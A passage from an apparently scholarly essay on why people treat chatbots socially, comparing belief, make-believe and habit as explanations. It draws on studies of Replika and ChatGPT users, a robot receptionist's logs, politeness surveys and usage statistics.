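Some of the best evidence for steps 4 and 5 comes from heavy chatbot users. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, an app marketed as a companion. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers also interviewed 30 heavy users of the two systems.

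Interviewees formed deep attachments to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Manoli and colleagues call this combination "bounded personhood". The user includes the chatbot socially but does not grant it everything a human companion would have, such as sentience and rights. The pattern appeared with both Replika and ChatGPT, even though OpenAI presents ChatGPT mainly as an assistant. People's uses of the two also overlapped, since some confided in ChatGPT and others got help with writing from Replika.

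This is good evidence that attachment doesn't require believing that the chatbot is a person. It is less clear whether these users were making believe. Manoli and colleagues describe them as grappling with the combination of attachment and disbelief, whereas readers don't usually struggle with their fondness for a character such as Elizabeth Bennet. The users' discomfort might mean that the chatbot seems more real to them than a character in a novel does. They may also have been embarrassed to tell an interviewer that they believed it was real, since many struggled to reconcile the relationship with social norms. To test for make-believe, interviewers could first ask what a user thinks the chatbot would want in some situation, and later ask whether it wants anything. A user who is making believe should answer the first question easily and say no to the second without sensing a contradiction.

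Heavy users who volunteer for a study about their chatbot are also very different from someone who asks one quick question about a sore knee. That person may not be attached to the chatbot or imagine much about it.

### Objections to the make-believe account

One objection is that fiction doesn't usually respond to its audience. A reader can't ask Sherlock Holmes about a case of their own. Roberts accepts this, and says chatbot fictions are distinctive because the user takes part in them and helps to make them up. But actors in improvised theatre also respond to the audience, and a video-game character may treat a player coldly after an earlier betrayal. A novel is therefore a poor comparison for a chatbot conversation, but the conversation can still be fiction, as games and improvised plays are.

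If users are only playing along with a character, it is harder to explain why they act on its advice. The runner with the knee problem really does cut back from 25 km a week, but few people would change their training because a doctor in a television drama recommended it. Mallory (2023) replies in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that chatbot outputs have no literal meaning but do have a meaning within a make-believe, and that people can still learn about the world from them.

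The idea relies on what philosophers call prop-oriented make-believe, in which people imagine something in order to learn or say something about a real object. Someone who says that a town is in the heel of Italy is pretending that the country is a boot, and the listener learns where the town is. Similarly, the runner could imagine an adviser speaking and treat the words like a reading from a scientific instrument that is usually right, a comparison Mallory makes.

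This explains how someone could sensibly learn from a fictional adviser, but users would have to judge the chatbot's accuracy separately from the character's charm. The population task gives some reason to think they can, since advice-taking rose with ratings of intelligence but not with ratings of consciousness. Roberts is less confident and warns that friendly, convincing characters may persuade users of false or unethical things. A chatbot can discuss real news in the same voice it uses to express sympathy, without marking which parts are fiction.

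Some users do come to believe that a chatbot has a mind. The most famous is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's LaMDA language model for discriminatory speech and became convinced that it was sentient and was being denied its rights. Google rejected the claim, and Lemoine later lost his job. A defender of the make-believe account can reply that it describes the usual response and doesn't have to cover everyone. Similarly, people have written to Sherlock Holmes at Baker Street for help, and at least a few of them may have believed he was real.

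But this reply leaves the account unable to predict who will cross the line, or when. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that comparing chatbots with interactive fiction gives some insight but doesn't remove worries about dependency and delusion. A user could always know that a character is invented and still depend on it too much.

The account is hard to test, mainly because few people say they are pretending. Reeves and Nass dismissed the possibility for this reason when they studied politeness to computers. One answer is that people can pretend without thinking about it. A child pouring tea from an empty toy pot doesn't keep thinking "this is pretend", but would be surprised if a cup turned out to be wet. If the runner's make-believe is like that, however, it starts to resemble a social habit, which people also follow without thinking. Unless the two explanations predict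 different behaviour, they then differ mostly in wording.

### Belief, make-believe and habit compared

They do make some different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

| | Belief | Make-believe | Automatic habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A reminder that it is an AI** | Little change, unless it persuades the user that AI has no mind | Spoils the mood briefly, but the user can go back to imagining | Weakens the reaction while the user is thinking about the reminder |
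| **Distraction** | Stronger reaction, because the user has less capacity to think of other explanations | Weaker reaction, because imagining a character takes attention | Stronger reaction, because resisting the habit takes attention |
| **Resetting the system** | Guilt or worry about harming it | Perhaps sadness, but no guilt | At most a moment's hesitation |
| **Months of use** | Depends on what the user learns about the system | Deepens as the story develops, or ends when it becomes repetitive | Fades as the user learns habits specific to chatbots |

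The prediction about distraction and belief comes from Waytz and colleagues, who note that people are especially likely to explain behaviour by mental states when they are too distracted to work out a more elaborate cause. The prediction about long use and habit holds only if people learned the habit rather than inherited it.

In the experiments with labels, participants who thought their partner was an AI still felt closer to it after trading confidences, so they didn't need to believe that a human was there. They might still have believed that the AI had a mind of its own. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a systematic review of research on artificial agents, which found that users consistently attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none. They did so most reliably when the system produced language and responded to their input, which a chatbot does much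 more fully than ordinary search.

People can attribute a belief to something and deny that it has any without contradicting themselves, as they often do with fiction. "Hamlet suspects his uncle" is true in the play, though nobody who says it thinks Hamlet exists. The review's findings therefore fit make-believe better than belief. They fit habit about as well as make-believe, because a person could talk about a machine's intentions out of habit and take it back when asked.

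If most people think ChatGPT feels next to nothing, as the low ratings for experience suggest, belief in its feelings can't explain why so many find it good company. Belief in its intelligence could still explain it, since people rated that much higher. But intelligence alone doesn't make something sociable, and people may think a chess program plans brilliantly yet still feel alone while playing against it.

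The evidence on long-term use does not help to choose between the three explanations. Jacobs and colleagues found that people with more prior exposure to chatbots attributed more mind to them, but other studies found no link with use, or found that ratings fell over time. Attachment could grow because the story is developing or because the user increasingly believes the chatbot has a mind. It could fade because a habit has weakened or because the character has become dull.

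People's complaints about losing a chatbot are ambiguous. The users who wanted GPT-4o back were plainly upset, but that could be concern for the model or grief at their own loss, as when a favourite series ends. Offering to reset a chatbot would be more informative. After several weeks of use, researchers could offer people a small payment to erase their chatbot's memory, first giving them a copy of any useful notes so that reluctance didn't just reflect lost information. They would then ask whether the user would miss the chatbot and, separately, whether erasing its memory would wrong it. If users are playing along with a character, many should say yes to the first question and no to the second. If they believe the chatbot has a mind, they should say yes to both. People who were only following a habit should accept the payment and say no to both.

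Distraction is the only row in the table where make-believe and habit lead to opposite predictions. E.-J. Lee's experiment with the flattering computer, in which a second task removed people's suspicion, gives some support to habit. But it wasn't a fair test of make-believe, because participants had no character to imagine beyond a source of compliments. A better experiment would have people remember a long number while talking with a chatbot, with some asking about a sore knee and others continuing a months-long conversation with a named companion. If distraction made the first group react more socially and the second group less, habit would explain the first result and make-believe the second.

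## Why one user meets a partner and another uses a tool

One runner with a sore knee may write "Hi, I hope you can help me" to a chatbot, while another with the same complaint types "knee pain stairs" to the same chatbot. Habit, belief and make-believe may each explain why people react socially to chatbots, but not why these two runners differ. A study of a much simpler machine found a similar split among its users and measured how far it extended through the rest of the conversation.

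### The robot receptionist

Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi, in *Receptionist or Information Kiosk* (2010), analysed 1,180 logged exchanges with Tank, a robot in a booth near the entrance of a building at Carnegie Mellon University. Tank had a caricature of a man's face on a screen and a synthetic voice, and visitors typed to it. It could give directions, look up office numbers, report the weather, and tell stories about its time at the CIA, its girlfriend and its dog. Like ELIZA, it replied by matching patterns in what people typed, and it often failed to understand them.

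Visitors opened 49.5% of the exchanges with a greeting. These exchanges lasted 78.4 seconds on average, compared with 31.4 seconds for the others, and visitors took 5.5 turns instead of 3.2. Part of the difference is the greeting itself, which often took up a turn.

Lee and colleagues then set aside 125 exchanges in which the visitor greeted Tank and left, and 110 in which the visitor didn't greet it and typed only insults or nonsense. The table gives the share of the remaining 945 exchanges in which visitors did each thing at least once.

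| What the visitor did | Greeted Tank | Did not greet Tank |
|---|---|---|
| **Made small talk** | 22% | 3% |
| **Built on Tank's last reply** | 35% | 23% |
| **Acknowledged a reply, for example with "ok"** | 23% | 15% |
| **Thanked Tank** | 16% | 7% |
| **Said goodbye** | 21% | 11% |
| **Asked an intrusive question** | 5% | 10% |
| **Typed keywords without a verb** | 23% | 30% |
| **Asked for practical information** | 50% | 52% |

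All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. The gap in small talk is the largest but probably the least informative, because "How are you?" is almost part of a greeting. Thanks and goodbyes come at the end of the exchange, so they are better evidence that people who greeted the robot also treated it differently. One visitor asked Tank for the women's room, got directions, and then said "we are leaving". Tank didn't recognize this or "have a good night", so the visitor tried "bye" and finally got a goodbye back.

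The difference in keyword use is much smaller. Nearly a quarter of the people who greeted Tank also typed phrases without a verb, as they might in a search engine, and most of those who didn't greet it never typed such phrases. Those who greeted Tank also gave it more direct orders (17% against 10%), although the researchers had predicted that they would avoid the style of computer commands. They typed more overall, so they had more chances to do anything at least once. However, the differences in topic, tone and sentence structure remained after Lee and colleagues controlled for the number of words or turns.

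People who greeted Tank were about as likely as those who didn't to want something practical from it. They were sociable while seeking practical help, as people are with a human receptionist.

### Two scripts for one machine

Lee and colleagues explain the difference with two scripts, either of which gets the visitor to the right room. Someone who sees Tank as a receptionist says hello, perhaps chats a little, asks a question, gets an answer and says goodbye. Someone who sees it as an information kiosk enters a request, waits for the output and corrects the request if the output is wrong.

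A greeting predicts the receptionist script because it is the script's first step, and people who start a script tend to finish it. For example, few people who sit down in a restaurant leave before ordering. Earlier research by Kerstin Fischer, which Lee and colleagues cite, similarly found that people who greeted a robot tended to instruct it in full sentences and call it "he" or "she".

The greeting may not have caused the rest, because visitors decided for themselves whether to say hello. Someone who is polite to everybody will greet and thank Tank whatever they think it is, and a visitor who is late for a meeting will skip the greeting, the small talk and the goodbye. Tank also answered "hello" with "Hello", which may have encouraged people to go on. Video from one week of the following year showed no link between greeting and a visitor's gender, apparent age or number of companions.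 The logs were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell whether staff who passed Tank every day treated it differently from first-time visitors. They could have tested whether the script itself matters by randomly switching the sign on the booth between "Receptionist" and "Information point".

A search box works only with the kiosk script, which has become a habit after years of typing keywords. Someone who types "hello" into it gets links instead of a greeting. A chatbot works with either script, so a runner can get a full answer by typing "knee pain stairs" or by saying hello before asking about the pain.

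The chatbot's replies may then widen the difference between the runners. It will probably answer a friendly opening in a friendly way, but it may answer three keywords with something closer to an encyclopedia entry. Each runner would have some evidence for their original view of the chatbot.

Users can also change how they treat the chatbot partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that longer coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the user hadn't come for that. A runner might similarly begin by typing keywords and end up discussing a divorce.

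### How often people greet and thank chatbots

Many people say they are polite to AI. In July 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked British adults how often they use words like "please" and "thank you" with virtual assistants, chatbots and other AI tools. Among those to whom the question applied, 67% answered "always" or "sometimes" and 14% answered "never". KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* describes a YouGov survey in which 43% of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries said they regularly use such words.

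Users are much less polite in real conversations. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to classify the user's tone in 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. It labelled 81.5% of them blunt, meaning the user made bare requests and didn't acknowledge the replies. Another 11.6% were neutral, 5.6% were polite and 0.9% were rude. The researchers checked the model's labels against their own on only ten conversations, so the exact shares are uncertain.

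The surveys and the logs may be consistent. Someone who writes "please" in one conversation out of ten can accurately answer that they are polite "sometimes". Each conversation got only one label, so a single "thanks" after an hour of commands may not have counted. People may also remember being more courteous than they were.

"Please" is also an ambiguous sign of a social response, because 36% of the people Ipsos surveyed thought politeness makes a helpful answer more likely. Thanks and goodbyes after the last answer are better evidence, since they can't improve an answer the user already has. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) gives examples from ChatGPT users, including "Thank you and have a great day!" Users can also treat the chatbot as a party to the exchange without being polite. The paper quotes an annoyed user who told ChatGPT that its answer was wrong, warned it that the question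 was coming again, and added "dont reply to this".

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) counted goodbyes in three collections of chatbot conversations. Users said goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot older than today's language models, in 11.5% of those on an app called Flourish, and in 11.8% of those from a study of loneliness. These rates are close to those of Tank's visitors with and without a greeting. More than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye, though longer conversations leave more room for one. Users never need to tell a chatbot that they are leaving, so those who do are probably following a script from human conversation. The rates may well be lower for ordinary practical questions, where people often get an answer and close the window.

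### Practical and personal use

Most chatbot use is practical. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages and games or role-play 0.4%, according to a summary by United Nations University.

The figures for Claude are similar. In 2025, Anthropic started from about 4.5 million conversations and classified 2.9% as affective, meaning an emotional or psychological need motivated the exchange. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports about 6% for personal guidance, a broader category that covers anyone asking what they should do in their own life. More than half of these conversations were about health or careers. The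 runner's "Should I stop running?" would count as personal guidance, though few people would call it emotional.

Surveys that count people find larger shares of emotional use than studies that count messages. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship and 42% to search for information. About half of the adults surveyed didn't use chatbots at all, so the first two figures come to roughly one in five users and one in 12. A person who asks 200 questions about work and one about a breakup counts among the one in five users but adds very little to the share of emotional messages.

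The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, a category that includes entertaining oneself. Of these users, 31% (about 8% of US adults) considered their chatbot a friend, and 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person.

All these figures describe what people use chatbots for, not how socially engaged they feel. Tank's visitors often wanted directions and still said goodbye. So the 1.9% does not show that the other 98% of messages come from people who feel they are using a tool. The low share of polite conversations is better evidence that most practical use is not very sociable, although a blunt user may still feel that somebody is answering.

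### Which users respond more socially

The three-factor theory predicts that people who want social contact will see a chatbot as more humanlike. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested this by randomly assigning 183 people to one of two daily tasks for 21 days. One group chatted with the companion app Replika for at least ten minutes a day. The control group spent the same time on the New York Times's word games, such as Wordle, which also involve typing words alone on a device. Of the 183 people, 155 finished, almost equally divided between the groups.

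On the first day, before they knew their task, participants rated how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to at that moment. They also filled in a standard 20-item loneliness questionnaire. Later, they rated how much their chatbot or word game seemed to have feelings, consciousness, agency and human-like qualities.

People who wanted more contact on the first day anthropomorphised Replika more over the three weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness made practically no difference (0.03). Some people in the control group also attributed a mind to the word games, but this barely correlated with their wish for contact (0.07).

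This part of the study is correlational, despite the random assignment, because researchers can't assign people a wish for company. Participants reported that wish before using Replika, so their ratings of it can't have caused the wish, but some other trait could have caused both. The control group helps to rule out one such trait, a tendency to give high ratings to everything. If people who wanted contact had that tendency, they should have rated the word games as more human-like too. The comparison is imperfect because few people are likely to see Wordle as human-like, so ratings of the games would vary little regardless of people's traits.

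Guingrich and Graziano also searched 29 measures from the first day for the best predictors of anthropomorphism. The wish for contact, general attitudes towards AI and the belief that AI has agency remained in both of their statistical models. One model used 20 predictors for only 78 people, so its details are unreliable. Belief in agency is also a partly circular predictor, because the anthropomorphism score included agency. Still, it seems sensible that someone who already likes AI and thinks it can plan will find a particular chatbot more human-like.

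Loneliness played a larger role in earlier experiments. According to Guingrich and Graziano's review, people attributed more mind to gadgets after being told they were likely to end up alone, and people who had written about a lonely time anthropomorphised a robot more. These experiments changed how people felt, so they are better evidence of cause than a questionnaire. But news of a lonely future may produce a sudden wish for company, whereas people who have been lonely for years may distrust others and stop looking for it. This is roughly how Guingrich and Graziano reconcile the results, and it would explain why a questionnaire about lasting loneliness predicted so little.

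Attachment style, a person's usual way of relating to people they are close to, may also matter more than loneliness. The same review cites a 2016 study by Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci in which attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. People with attachment anxiety worry that others will leave them or don't really love them, and they tend to crave closeness. The result is correlational and predates modern chatbots, so applying it to ChatGPT is an extrapolation.

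Some people may also anthropomorphise more in general. Lee and colleagues mention studies of hospital delivery robots in which some employees saw the robot as human-like and others saw it as a machine. If this tendency is stable, a questionnaire about how much people see human traits in cars, pets or the weather should predict how they react to their first chatbot. They would have to answer it before using one, since months with a chatbot could change their answers.

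### Fading and growing with use

Politeness declines even within a single session. Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, had 1,684 people complete a series of text tasks with a conversational AI. Participants became less polite as they went on, apart from a brief recovery at the start of a second task, and their politeness fell faster than in a comparison set of conversations between humans. The recovery fits the idea that people follow a script, because a new task is like a new encounter and calls for opening courtesies again. People whose AI had a human-like picture stayed polite for longer. Daily users of AI were no less polite once the researchers adjusted for other differences, so the decline within a session doesn't seem to accumulate over months of use.

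In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) also found a decline when they compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. The proportion of requests with polite or similar social wording fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. The number of purely social prompts, such as greetings or thanks, fell from 23 to 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT gained many users between those years, so the decline may have come from newcomers who were blunter from the start rather than from existing users changing their habits.

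Šekrst and Karlić see the decline as a sign that people treat the system as an instrument. But people also drop formal courtesies as they get to know each other. Someone may say "could you possibly" to a stranger and "pass the salt" to a sister. The other changes in the prompts are just as ambiguous. Users increasingly wrote fragments that left out what they wanted done, typing "to English" where they might once have typed "translate this to English". This looks like a search query, but it often works only because the chatbot has the earlier messages, just as people in conversation understand a fragment from what was said before.

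Studies that follow the same people for weeks have mixed results. In the three-week experiment by Croes and Antheunis that Heyselaar cites, 118 people came to like a chatbot less and disclosed less to it, and at the end they didn't see it as a friend. Guingrich and Graziano also summarise studies with the opposite result. In interviews over 12 weeks, 28 new Replika users described relationships that formed gradually. In a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues, people who had to discuss personal matters with a modern chatbot for about ten minutes a day became more attached to it, though not more dependent on it.

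This may be partly because the conversations covered different subjects and partly because the three-week experiment used a weaker chatbot. People who talk about their close relationships every day give a chatbot more to respond to than people who are just getting acquainted with it. The 12-week study also recruited people who had chosen Replika themselves, and they were presumably more open to a relationship with a chatbot than the average person.

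Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up suggests that lasting interest in Replika may be unusual. Four weeks after the experiment, only 14 of the 65 people who answered in the Replika group had kept using it at all without being paid to, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. Only six said they were still using Replika. A survey of long-term users would reach people like those six and miss people like the other 59, so it could find strong attachment even if most people who try a companion chatbot soon lose interest.
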